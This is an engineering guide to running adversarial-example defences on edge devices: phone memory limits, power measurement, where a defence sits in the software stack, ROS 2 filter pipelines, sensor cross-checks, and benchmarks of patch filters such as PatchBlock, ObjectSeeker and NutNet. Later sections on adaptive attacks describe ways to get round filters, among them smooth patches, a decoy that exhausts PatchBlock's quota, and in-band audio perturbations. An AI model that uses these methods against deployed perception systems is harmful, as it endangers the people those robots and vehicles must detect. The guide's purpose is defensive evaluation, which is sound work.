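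Moving a defence to another processor may not avoid the heat. On the Jetson, Lu and colleagues found that each 1 °C rise in the main processor warmed the graphics processor by 0.72 °C, because the two share a heat sink. The defence and the model therefore need testing together, for as long as they will run once deployed.

### Memory on phones

The memory available to an app can be much less than the phone's specification suggests. Android 17 limits how much each app can use. On an 8 GB phone, the limit is 5 GiB while the app is visible and 3 GiB when it is not, according to Google's *Memory Limiter* documentation. If an app exceeds its limit, the system compresses some of the app's memory and drops file data that can be reloaded, which slows the app down. If the app's memory use keeps growing, the system may close it. Google introduced the limits on its Pixel phones and expects more manufacturers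 to adopt them over the coming year.

The Play Store will apply stricter memory thresholds from February 2027. For an app on an 8 GB phone, they will be 2.25 GB in the foreground and 1.5 GB in the background, according to The Next Web's *Google will limit how much memory Android apps can use* (2026). Apps that exceed them may become harder to find in the store. These figures are close to the engineer's rule of thumb in *Mobile AI is different* that an app can reliably use about 2 GB on such a phone.

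Suppose an app contains a language model with 3 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, so the weights take 1.5 GB. Adding a guard model half that size brings the total to 2.25 GB, the whole foreground allowance. Google says the store's count excludes files, so weights that the runtime reads directly from a file may not count in full. Android Authority's *Google's upcoming app memory limits could help budget phones run smoothly* (2026) says it is unclear how the rules will apply to apps that run AI models locally.

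On the iPhone 17 Pro, Geyko and colleagues found that an app could use only about 6 GB of the phone's 12 GB of memory, even with Apple's special permission to use more than usual. iOS closes an app as soon as it exceeds the limit. Peak memory therefore matters more than average memory, and the builder should record it while the model and the defence are both working on their largest inputs.

### Measuring power, and the tools for each device

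The most reliable place to measure power is the supply cable. Liao and colleagues put a power monitor there and compared its readings with those from the Jetson's built-in sensor. The sensor showed only about 76% of the true figure because it leaves out the fan's power use and losses elsewhere on the board.

Energy use is harder to measure on phones. Android reports battery current and voltage, but iOS gives apps only the battery level, which changed in steps of 5% when Geyko and colleagues measured it. At an extra 0.6 W, the filter in the earlier phone example would take 77 minutes to use 5% of the battery, so a fair comparison takes several hours with the filter and several without. Estimating power in software from processor activity is quicker, but *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that such estimates can be wrong when a phone is throttling.

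| To measure | Android | iPhone | Small computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | Perfetto; `dumpsys meminfo` for a snapshot | Memory counter in the inference runtime | Operating system's memory counters |
| Heat and throttling | Temperature sensors and clock speeds | `ProcessInfo.thermalState`, which has four levels | `vcgencmd get_throttled` on a Raspberry Pi; `tegrastats` on a Jetson |
| Power | `BatteryManager` | `UIDevice.batteryLevel` | INA228 monitor or USB power meter on the supply cable |

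Google's *Monitor memory usage* guide recommends catching short peaks with memory traces, which Perfetto can record and search. Developers can also impose a lower memory limit on a test phone with the command `am memory-limiter` and see how the app behaves. Some of Android's sensors are harder to reach, and *Efficient Deployment of Vision-Language Models on Mobile Devices* (2025) used a phone with root access to get low-level readings.

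Apple's thermal state indicator lags behind a phone's actual speed. After an hour of training, Geyko and colleagues' iPhone regained 95% of its lost speed within six minutes of stopping, but the indicator took 26 minutes to return to normal. An app that waited for the indicator before turning a defence back on would leave the defence off about 20 minutes longer than necessary.

Measuring also uses some of the budget. Marasini and Zhou's logging software reduced the frame rate by 1.9%, so a builder should time the system again with logging turned off.

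## Choosing where in the software stack the defence runs

A defence can run at any point between the sensor and the final decision. If it runs near the sensor, it can protect every program on the device, but it has no information about what those programs use the data for. Moving it close to the model lets it check exactly what the model receives, but then it protects only that model. The table lists the options in order, starting at the sensor.

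| Position | What it can see | What it can help stop | Access to the model? | Who can update it | How data could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or driver | Raw signal from one sensor | Sound, light or radio interference with that sensor | No | Sensor or device maker | Someone inserts false data after the driver |
| Application preprocessing | One app's input, before or after resizing | Faint noise and some patches | No, only the input format | App developer | Another app reads the camera, or code calls the model directly |
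| Shared middleware or operating-system service | Streams from several sensors, with their times | Attacks on any subscribing program, and disagreement between sensors | No | Robot builder or operating-system maker | A program reads the raw stream |
| Inference runtime | Final tensor, scores and sometimes intermediate values | Inputs that cause unusual activity in the model | Usually | App developer, or operating-system maker if apps share it | An app brings its own runtime |
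| Accelerator | Values inside the network as it runs | The same inputs, possibly sooner | Yes | Chip maker | The runtime leaves some operations on the main processor |
| Monitor outside the processor | Power use or similar signals, but no image | Inputs that change how the chip behaves | No, but it needs recordings of the model running | Device maker | The model runs on a chip that the monitor doesn't measure |
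| Gateway | Whatever its devices send | Attacks that show up across several devices | Only if it runs the model again | Site operator | The device acts before the gateway replies, or uses another connection |
| Cloud | Uploads from many sites | Attacks that need a large model to detect, and results altered on the device | It can use its own private model | Service operator | The device is offline or decides alone |

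Hershkovitz and Oren's *Engineering Sensor Spoofing Protection into the Android Operating System* mentions physical defences at the sensor, such as padding and duplicate sensors, as well as firmware that varies when it samples the signal. These defences require no changes to apps or the operating system, but the builder needs the sensor maker's help.

An attacker can also enter the system through the sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) deals with malware inside a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. It recommends secure boot and signed firmware first, followed by runtime checks that the LiDAR is still running approved code. It puts comparing the LiDAR's output with that of other sensors last, because a compromised LiDAR can keep sending plausible data.

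Most phone developers can run a defence only in their own app, in a runtime they ship with it, or on a server. A check in the app can use knowledge of the task. A passport reader, for example, can reject a picture that has no passport in it. If the check is in the runtime, nothing can alter the input between the check and the model. Neither check helps if the attacker controls the phone, as in the identity-app example.

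A power monitor on a separate chip can keep working after an attacker has taken over the main processor, although it can only raise an alarm. Gateways and cloud servers can run larger defences, but they can't undo what a device has already done.

### Three faults of placement

**The app resizes the image after the check.** Shrinking a 1920 × 1080 frame to 224 × 224 reduces about 2.07 million pixels to 50,176. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one original pixel for each new one and ignores the rest. An attacker who can edit the image file and knows which pixels the app will copy can therefore control the model's entire input by changing only 2.4% of the frame. A detector that examines the full frame before resizing receives the other 97.6% unchanged. Bilinear resizing without smoothing uses at most four original pixels for each new one, which is still less than 10% of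 the frame.

Resizing can cause false alarms too. If the app shrinks the frame by averaging each group of about 41 pixels into one, independent random noise becomes about six times weaker (√41 ≈ 6.4). A detector on the full-size frame may then flag noise that hardly reaches the model.

A tester can find this fault by saving the tensor that the runtime receives, running the detector on it, and comparing the result with the detector's result on the full frame. Huang and colleagues list manipulation of preprocessing as a separate type of attack and argue that the system must protect the input from capture to the model. The easiest remedy is to check the image after the last resize. A defence that needs the full resolution can do the resizing itself and pass on the resized image.

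**Another program skips the filter.** A builder who tests a filter only with the program it was meant for may never notice that a second program reads the raw stream. The fault shows up when the two programs disagree about the same attacked frame. It also shows up in the list of programs that read the raw stream, where any program other than the filter is unprotected. In ROS 2, the command `ros2 topic info --verbose` prints this list.

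**Intermediate values may be unavailable on an accelerator.** Some detectors read the values a network computes in its middle layers. But when a runtime hands a group of operations to an accelerator, it normally gets back only the group's final outputs. The detector may then stop with an error, or read old or empty values and score every input as normal. A sudden slowdown is another sign of this problem, because the runtime may have moved operations back to the main processor to supply the missing values.

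The runtime's choice of processor also depends on free memory and scheduling, according to Huang and colleagues, so a detector that works on one phone can fail on another. Developers can declare the middle layer as an extra output of the model so that the accelerator returns it. Returning a layer of 56 × 56 × 64 one-byte values at 30 frames a second transfers only 6 MB a second, but interrupting the accelerator's work may add more overhead than moving the data. Developers should then run a known adversarial input on every supported type of phone and confirm that the detector's score changes.

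### A filter in ROS 2

Suppose the delivery robot's camera publishes frames on a topic called `/camera/raw`. A filter subscribes to that topic, cleans each frame and republishes it on `/camera/clean`. The person-spotting model, the navigation program and the video recorder subscribe to the clean frames. In ROS 2, each of these five programs is a node.

At 30 frames a second, each copy of a stream of 6.2 MB frames moves 187 MB a second. If every node runs as a separate process and each delivery makes one copy, the robot copies each frame four times, compared with three times without the filter. The four copies move 746 MB a second, and packing and unpacking the messages can add more. A board that copies 5 GB a second takes about 1.2 ms to copy one frame.

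ROS 2 can avoid copies between nodes that share a process. ROS 2's *Setting up efficient intra-process communication* demonstrates this with a camera node, a node that writes text on the image, and a viewer. Each node hands ownership of the frame to the next (in C++, through a `unique_ptr`), so the middle node can edit the image in place, as a filter would. All three nodes print the same memory address for the frame, which shows that they are using the same copy. When the demonstration adds a second viewer, ROS 2 has to make a copy, because two nodes can't own the same frame. On the robot, a node that took ownership of raw frames alongside the filter would require copying another 187 MB a second, and the filter wouldn't protect it.

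There are also ways to avoid copies between processes:

- Loaned messages let two processes share memory. ROS 2's *Configure Zero Copy Loaned Messages* lists three transports, of which only Fast DDS supports them. The messages must have a fixed size, which rules out the standard image message. ROS 2 also turns the feature off for subscribers by default because it is not yet safe for them.
- *ROS 2 Agnocast* (2025), from the University of Tokyo, presents software that also shares messages of variable size. It works for C++ programs on Linux and needs few changes to existing code.
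- Since May 2026, nodes can pass a frame to each other while it stays in a graphics chip's memory, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*. This suits a filter that runs on the graphics chip. At release it worked only with Fast DDS.

Copying can return without warning. According to ROS Index's *rosidl_buffer_backends* page, the graphics-memory feature automatically falls back to the main processor where the hardware or software doesn't support sharing. In *Predictability of zero-copy message transport*, a thread on the ROS developers' forum, a user lists at least seven things that might cause copying, including the number of subscribers and the type of pointer, and asks for a better way to detect it than printing memory addresses. A builder should check the addresses and time the whole pipeline again after adding any subscriber.

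ROS 2 can also control which programs publish and subscribe to a topic. ROS 2's *Setting access controls* describes a signed file that lists the topics a program may use and denies access to the rest. With the security strategy set to "Enforce", a program that tries to use another topic fails to start.

These permissions conflict with the main way of avoiding copies. White and Arguedas (2020), in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, explain that nodes in one process share memory and normally share one identity and one set of permissions. If all five nodes ran together, a flaw in the video recorder could expose the raw frames and let an attacker publish false "clean" ones. A sensible compromise is to combine only the camera and the filter:

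| Process | May publish | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and filter | Raw and clean frames | Raw frames |
| Person-spotting model | Detected people | Clean frames |
| Navigation | Movement commands | Clean frames, detected people |
| Video recorder | Nothing | Clean frames |

Each process also needs access to a few topics that ROS 2 uses internally. This arrangement leaves three copies of each frame, the same number as without the filter. If the filter also shrinks the frame for the person-detection model, that model's stream falls from 187 to 4.5 MB a second, and no later step resizes the image.

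Permissions don't protect a message that an attacker changes before the security layer handles it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) tested this kind of attack on a robot performing a pick-and-place task, 100 times with ROS 2's security features and 100 times without. In all 200 runs, the robot carried out unauthorized actions while the operator's screen showed normal ones. The forged data also got past every detector tested at least 87% of the time. The builder therefore has to protect the robot's own software as well as the messages.

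### Checks that compare several sensors

Middleware is a good place to compare sensors because it already receives their data, with a timestamp on each message. A defence in the camera's driver cannot check whether the radar also detects a car that the camera shows.

A model that combines sensors does not necessarily check them against each other. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine camera and radar data. They attacked one sensor at a time, using eight image distortions, such as blur or an extra lens, and three kinds of radar corruption. Moderate image distortions caused severe errors even though the radar data was intact, because the models depend heavily on the camera's denser detail. They recommend explicit checks for disagreement between the sensors.

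Savva and colleagues paired an ordinary camera with an infrared one. The system used the infrared result wherever the two cameras' object detectors drew boxes that overlapped by more than half. This raised the score for finding and labelling objects from 39.87% to 53.31% on clean images, and from 16.23% to 20.89% on images with random noise. The noise still removed about 60% of the score with or without infrared, and a designed attack might do more damage than random noise. The rule also does nothing when the infrared camera finds no matching object, which is when a consistency check should raise an alarm.

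Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, built an explicit check that runs as a separate module beside a self-driving system. It receives the camera frames, the vehicle's estimated position and direction, and the boxes from the object detector. The module picks out distinctive points that stay visible from frame to frame, such as the corner of a building, and calculates where they are in three dimensions. From the vehicle's supposed movement, it predicts where each point should appear in the next frame. It then averages the distance between prediction and reality over all n points:

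**error = (1/n) · Σ ‖actual position − predicted position‖**

If a false GPS signal shifts the vehicle's estimated position but the camera's view doesn't shift to match, the error grows. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the corner is 20 m ahead. A false sideways jump of 1 m moves the predicted point by 1,000 × 1/20 = 50 pixels, which is easy to notice. A false drift of 1 cm per frame moves it by only half a pixel each frame, so a check that compares only neighbouring frames could miss it.

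In a simulator running the Apollo 7.0 driving system, PhyScout detected every type of spoofing tested within 100 ms, while earlier checks of this kind took hundreds of milliseconds. It needed one ordinary processor and no graphics chip. Xu and colleagues also tried it on a real vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in 100 ms, so a warning would usually come in time to slow down.

An object's movement can also reveal that its label is wrong. *That Person Moves Like A Car* presents PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its path and takes the car's own speed into account. It detected 99% of adaptive attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the 5% rate applied to each object, a car passing 1,000 objects an hour would raise 50 false alarms an hour, far too many for emergency braking but perhaps acceptable for triggering a second check.

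A device that has only cameras can look for other kinds of disagreement. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the results of several models on the same image, such as one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. This adds little computation if the device already runs those models. *AD²* (2026) trains a detector to find inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive frames.

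*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that makes a non-existent object appear to both camera and LiDAR. It succeeded in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%). An attempt counted as a success if a LiDAR model detected the false object, so the figure doesn't show how often the attack would get past a check that compares the two sensors. Such a check would at least force the attacker to make both fakes appear in the same place at the same time.

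The check also depends on correct timing. The ROS 2 system in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) pairs camera and LiDAR messages by their timestamps, and an attacker who disrupts the timing makes it combine data from different moments. At ten frames a second, an error of one frame is 100 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. An error of that size could trigger a false alarm or make the system misjudge where an obstacle is, so the middleware should also reject messages whose timestamps don't fit their arrival times.

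### An early proposal for pervasive systems

Interest in protecting machine learning in middleware began with a different problem, that of attackers supplying false training data. *Securing Pervasive Systems Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Lagesse, Burkard and Perez, deals with computers built into everyday surroundings that keep learning from new data. An attacker might, for example, teach a smart home to turn on the oven when its owner leaves for work instead of when they come home.

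Lagesse and colleagues proposed sending some requests as tests, for which the system could check the answer. A data source that gave corrupted answers would risk detection. Let B be what the attacker gains from corrupted data that the system accepts, and C what detection costs them. If a share t of requests are tests, an attacker who always cheats gains (1 − t)·B − t·C per request on average. This falls to zero when:

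**t = B / (B + C)**

If an attacker loses four times as much when detected as they gain from a success, testing 20% of requests is enough to remove any expected gain from cheating. The paper calls this ratio the attack rate, but in this calculation it is the testing rate.

The paper described work in progress and gave no results. Its method also doesn't transfer well to adversarial inputs at run time. A data source that gets caught can lose future business, but a stranger who holds a patch up to a camera has no future business to lose and can't be asked for an image with a known answer.

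### One shared defence or one for each app

Saving processing time is often the best reason to share a defence. If three programs on the robot each ran their own 30 ms filter on the same processor, filtering would take 90 ms per frame, but a new frame arrives every 33 ms. One shared filter takes 30 ms, just short enough to finish before the next frame. The builder also has only one filter to update when someone finds a way around it.

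But a shared filter that crashes can leave all three programs without camera input, and an attack that gets past the filter reaches all of them. The filter also has to suit every program. Smoothing that removes faint noise may cause no problems for the navigation program but could blur a number plate that another program has to read.

Hershkovitz and Oren examined where to run a defence for gyroscopes, the sensors that measure a phone's rotation. A loudspeaker playing the right frequency can shake the moving part inside a gyroscope and corrupt its readings. On Android, the readings pass from the driver through a hardware layer to a system service, which delivers them to apps. Their detector is a small neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal readings, collected from 82 people as they walked, typed, played a game and did other everyday activities. It reconstructs corrupted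 readings badly, so a large reconstruction error marks them as suspicious.

A detector for suspicious sensor readings can be installed in three ways. If it runs in the operating system alone, it protects every existing app by withholding suspicious readings. If the operating system also offers a new programming interface, the detector can pass readings on with a trust value, and each app decides what to do. A game might ignore a doubtful reading, while a drone controller might land the drone. A detector installed in a single app protects only that app.

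The detector worked in real time on modern phones but was too demanding for the main processor in older ones. One test phone had no physical gyroscope and estimated rotation from other sensors, so it was left out of the evaluation. An operating-system maker would have to handle such hardware differences across every model it supports, while an app developer could choose not to support a phone.

The trust value is a good pattern for cameras and microphones too. A shared service can do the computationally heavy analysis once and publish a score with each frame, and each program can set its own threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do. Programs also need a rule for missing scores, because otherwise an attacker could turn off the defence by crashing the service. A recorder can carry on without a score, but a robot should slow down or stop.

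## Cleaning inputs before the model sees them

An input filter suits a builder who cannot retrain a finished model, because the filter only has to return an image in the format the model expects. Printed patches are harder to filter out than faint noise, because most filters have to find a patch before they can remove it. On an edge device, they also have to finish before the next frame arrives.

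### PatchBlock, step by step

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for embedded boards that runs on the main processor while the model runs on the graphics chip. It needs neither retraining nor access to the model.

PatchBlock first slides a 50 × 50 pixel window across the image and treats each position as a chunk. If the window moved 10 pixels at a time, a 224 × 224 image would give 18 × 18 = 324 overlapping chunks. Smaller chunks would locate a patch more precisely but take longer to process.

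It then measures how closely each chunk's pixel values are related to those of its neighbours, using a quantity called mutual information:

**I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log( p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )**

Here p(x,y) is how often value x in the chunk occurs together with value y in the neighbour, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each value occurs overall. If every pixel is either black or white, and both are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit when the two regions always match and 0 when one is no help in guessing the other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that chunks overlapping a patch have abnormally high mutual information. They originally compared each chunk with the whole image, but comparing it only with its neighbours reduced the time for this step from about 250 ms to 60 ms on a laptop.

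An isolation forest, a set of decision trees, picks out the unusual chunks. Each tree takes a sample of 30% of the chunks and keeps splitting them into groups by their values. An unusual chunk ends up alone after a few splits, while an ordinary one stays in a group for longer. PatchBlock looks for the split that best separates two groups, which takes fewer steps than splitting at random, as standard isolation forests do. It treats the most unusual 1% of chunks, about three of the 324, as suspect.

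The last step flattens the suspect chunks with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a chunk M as a sum of simple patterns:

**M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …**

Each term combines one column of numbers, u, with one row, vᵀ, and the weights σ get smaller from left to right. PatchBlock keeps the first terms, which hold 85–90% of the chunk's information, drops the rest and puts the chunk back. A plain stretch of road should look much the same afterwards, but an intricate patch loses fine detail that it may need in order to work.

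On a Jetson Orin Nano, the common image classifier ResNet-50 labelled 78.55% of clean images correctly. Adding a patch to the images reduced this to 3.05%, and the filter raised it to 66.0%, restoring about five-sixths of the lost accuracy. The filter also raised the accuracy of two other classifiers from below 1% to 65.45% and 78.10%.

PatchBlock also restored a person detector's score from 14.28% to 92.86% on one set of photographs. Those percentages match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, which suggests the test was very small.

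Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but their tables don't include results for filtered clean images. This omission matters because the filter flattens the top-ranked 1% of chunks even when the image contains no patch. A builder who expects few attacks should measure that loss first, since most of the camera's images will be clean.

### What PatchBlock does to the frame rate

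On every device Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested, the filter is slower than the model, so it limits the frame rate even when the two run in parallel. This contradicts their argument that the filter adds negligible overhead because it and the model use different processors. The table gives their times for ResNet-50 and the resulting frame rates, assuming a perfect pipeline that handles one image at a time.

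| Device | Filter | Model | Frames/s without filter | Frames/s with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 72 ms | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Jetson Orin, 12-core | 204 ms | 61 ms | 16.3 | 4.9 |
| Laptop | 74 ms | 18 ms | 55.9 | 13.6 |

The small board loses 77% of its frame rate, and each frame takes 390 ms to pass through both stages instead of 72 ms.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest filtering images in batches of two to four. This helps only if filtering a single image leaves some of the processor's cores idle. In the best case, four cores would each filter one image in 318 ms, giving 12.6 frames a second. But the first image of each batch would wait about 240 ms for the other three to arrive, so its total delay would be about 630 ms.

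Person detection uses larger images, of 416 × 416 pixels, and PatchBlock takes 1.38 seconds to filter each one on the small board. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time, so PatchBlock is too slow for a vehicle or for the delivery robot, which has to stop for people.

The filter's delay of about a third of a second is acceptable where a device takes occasional pictures and can wait for the answer, such as a gate that photographs each visitor. On a camera that classifies one picture every five seconds, the filter would run only 6% of the time. The number-plate camera is a less obvious case. A car at 50 km/h takes about 0.94 seconds to drive from 15 metres away to 2 metres, so at 3.1 frames a second the camera would process only three frames of it. If the camera instead records 13 frames and filters them afterwards, it needs about four seconds per car, which is fast enough for a quiet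 road if nobody needs an instant alert.

For battery devices, a rough upper limit on the filter's energy use is about 8 J per image, which is the board's maximum power (25 W) multiplied by the filter's running time (0.318 s). Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate 15.83 J per batch, but they used a laptop's power sensors, so their estimate is a poor guide to the board's energy use.

### Other filters on one scale

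Wu and colleagues timed several filters while evaluating AdROD, their own defence for driverless cars. They expressed each filter's time as a multiple of the time their undefended object detector takes to process one image.

Gradient smoothing softens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Segment-and-Complete uses a second neural network to outline a suspected patch, completes the outline to a regular shape and removes what is inside. JPEG compression discards fine detail across the whole image. ObjectSeeker hides one part of the image after another and runs the object detector on each version.

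The frame rates in the table are calculated from the undefended detector's 66.9 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older embedded board. The clean score is mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds and labels objects, on unattacked images.

| Filter | Time (undefended = 1) | Frames/s | Clean score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 67 | 56.2% | – |
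| Gradient smoothing | 1.1 | 61 | 47.2% | 9.0 |
| Segment-and-Complete | 5.6 | 12 | 55.8% | 0.4 |
| JPEG | 6.7 | 10 | 53.7% | 2.5 |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 0.7 | 55.7% | 0.5 |

Gradient smoothing takes almost no time but loses the most accuracy, because the outlines of real objects also have sharp differences. Segment-and-Complete takes much longer but hardly affects clean images. JPEG is surprisingly slow for such a common operation, which Wu and colleagues attribute to encoding on the main processor. A device with a hardware JPEG encoder might run it much faster. These multiples depend on the balance between a device's processors, so they are useful only for drawing up a shortlist.

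The table omits Jedi, a filter that looks for areas with unusually unpredictable pixel values, because it was available only in MATLAB, which would have made the comparison unfair. Chattopadhyay and colleagues timed Jedi at 1.133 seconds per image, 3.6 times as long as PatchBlock.

### What a certified defence offers for its cost

ObjectSeeker is slow because it is a certified defence, one that comes with a proof. It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and ObjectSeeker hides each part in turn, which makes 2 × (30 + 30) = 120 masked images. It then combines the object detector's results from the masked images and the original.

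Suppose a line separates the patch from enough of a person for the model to recognize them. In the version of the image with the patch's side masked, the pattern on the patch has no effect because the model never receives it. If such a line exists for every position where the patch could be, no pattern can hide that person, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence, which is a guarantee the other filters here can't provide.

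The proof covers only attacks that fit its assumptions about the number and size of patches. It applies to attacks that hide an object, so it does not rule out one that makes a plate reader return a false number. It also does not apply when the patch covers most of the object. Wu and colleagues found ObjectSeeker less effective against patches that overlap their target. With a patch on a stop sign, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 72.8% to 65.1%.

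Computation grows quickly with the number of patches. Trying every pair of the 120 masks would take 7,140 model runs, or nearly two minutes per image at 15 ms each. Even with one patch, the defence processes only 0.7 frames a second, too slow for live video. A certified defence makes more sense for a single high-stakes image, and only if the likely attack satisfies its assumptions.

### Locating a patch is not enough

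Researchers often test their own filters against a few attacks they choose themselves, which makes published results hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions, using 11 object detectors and 94 patches made with 13 attack methods. Scores are average precision for finding people who carry a patch, and the average without a defence was 30.7%.

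| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| Gradient smoothing | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Segment-and-Complete | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |

NutNet, which learns what ordinary images look like and masks the areas that don't fit, had the highest average score, and its lowest score was far above the lowest scores of the other defences. It was also among the faster defences. PAD was almost as good on average but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most edge devices. Gradient smoothing beat several more elaborate methods.

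In a separate test with a single patch and one object detector, NutNet scored 87.4% and ObjectSeeker 69.2%. A builder who chooses ObjectSeeker for its certified guarantee may therefore give up average performance as well as time.

NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, while NutNet was average. Against one natural-looking patch, NAPGuard's masks overlapped the true patch by 35% and NutNet's by 13%, yet the model was better at finding people after NutNet (81.3%) than after NAPGuard (74.0%). Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and an accurate mask helps little if the person behind it is still hard to recognize. The defences also located larger patches more easily but protected the model less well against them. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the model finds the attacked object.

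They also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone, at several distances, angles and light levels. Defences that had done well on digital images generally did well on the photographs too. PAD was the exception, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. A robot that has to stop for people could be less safe with PAD than with no filter.

### A cost that the builder can adjust

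Most of these defences don't let the builder adjust their running time. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) presents one that does. SpaNN is a detector rather than a filter, but its output could determine when a slower filter runs.

SpaNN reads the activity in the first layer of the protected model. It marks every point whose activity exceeds some fraction of the maximum, groups neighbouring marked points into clusters, and records the number of points, the number of clusters and how spread out the clusters are. It repeats this with other fractions. A patch affects how these numbers change as the fraction increases, and a small neural network learns to recognize the difference.

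The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the number of thresholds. The table shows the share of images that SpaNN classified correctly. Half of the images had a patch.

| Thresholds | Relative work | Photographs of people | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 96.5% | 92.7% |

Byrd Victorica and colleagues recommend ten thresholds as a good compromise. Using 50 takes more time and can reduce accuracy, perhaps because the small network fits its training images too closely. They measured running times on a server with a graphics card, so a builder would have to repeat the measurements on the device itself. Those tests should use clean images, which take slightly longer to process than attacked ones and make up nearly all of a camera's input.

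SpaNN's accuracy is 97.6% with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.9% if every error were a false alarm. At 30 frames a second, that would be more than one false alarm a second. SpaNN also needs training for each model and type of image, and it may be unable to access the model's first layer on some accelerators.

### How attackers get around fixed rules

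A filter that follows a fixed rule tells the attacker what to avoid. Gradient smoothing looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can add a penalty for them when designing the patch:

**minimize (attack loss + λ · roughness)**

The attack loss is low when the patch fools the model. Roughness is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. The result is a smooth patch with few sharp edges for the filter to detect.

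Wu and colleagues tested such a patch on images of stop signs, and square and rectangular patches on people. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

| Filter | Ordinary patch, stop sign | Smooth patch, stop sign | Square patch, person | Rectangular patch, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 37.5% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Gradient smoothing | 52.1% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 56.3% |
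| Segment-and-Complete | 72.8% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 63.5% |
| Jedi | 65.5% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 58.7% |
| JPEG | 75.1% | 36.0% | 56.7% | 67.4% |

Against the smooth patch, gradient smoothing and Jedi were worse than no filter. The patch succeeded on only about ten more of the 256 signs with gradient smoothing, but on about 28 more with Jedi. But against the undefended model, the smooth patch succeeded about half as often as the ordinary one.

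Segment-and-Complete shows how much a patch's shape can matter. It was built mainly for square patches with fine texture and stopped most of those, but it had little effect on rectangular patches and none on the stop signs. JPEG compression made hardly any difference in any column, because it removes faint noise but leaves a bold pattern intact.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, cause similar trouble. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the filters' training data, which contained few such patches. Retraining three defences on a wider collection raised their scores by about 15 points on average. Against one printed-cloak pattern that was not in the new training data, Segment-and-Complete improved from 4.2% to 71.3%, but another defence improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Retraining a filter doesn't make it any slower, so it is worth trying before switching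 to a heavier one.

An attacker can also treat the filter and the model as one larger model and optimize the patch against both. When Zheng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, Segment-and-Complete was easy to bypass. PAD held up well because its large segmentation model makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and a diffusion-based filter held up better than NutNet because its random steps interfere with the optimization. Both of these defences require extra computation. Jedi also resisted fairly well, since a patch with less of the unpredictability that Jedi detects is usually weaker.

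Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about PatchBlock, but their experiments use published patches that were designed without it in mind. One attack worth testing would exploit the filter's fixed 1% quota by placing a second, stranger-looking print in the scene as a decoy. If the decoy's chunks used up the quota, the real patch would reach the model unchanged.

### Filtering speech

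Voice assistants face a similar problem. Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen, who propose a defence called SpotOn, describe an attack on keyword spotting, the step in which a small device listens for spoken commands. A person hears one harmless keyword, but the device detects another and carries out the wrong command.

A low-pass filter is a simple audio filter that removes sound above a chosen frequency. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an earlier test of one on DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer. The filter recovered the original label for 90.11% of recordings altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack, but noticeably reduced DeepSpeech's general accuracy. This loss of accuracy is plausible because consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy at high frequencies.

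Filtering sound on a device adds little delay. Suppose a microphone takes 16,000 samples a second, and a symmetrical filter computes each output sample as a weighted sum of 101 input samples. The filter delays the sound by 50 samples, or 3.1 ms. It needs about 1.6 million multiplications a second, which would occupy a microcontroller capable of 100 million for less than 2% of the time. If the software has to collect sound in 10 ms blocks for the filter, that adds up to another 10 ms. The user wouldn't notice the delay in either case, so the loss of accuracy matters far more.

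An attacker can get around this filter quite easily. A low-pass filter F is linear, so F(x + d) = F(x) + F(d), where x is the input and d is the attacker's change. If d contains only frequencies that the filter lets through, F(d) is almost the same as d, and the change reaches the model nearly intact. Filters with steps that have no usable gradient aren't safe either, because an attacker can find changes by trial and error. The same 2018 paper describes such an attack on a speech-command model.

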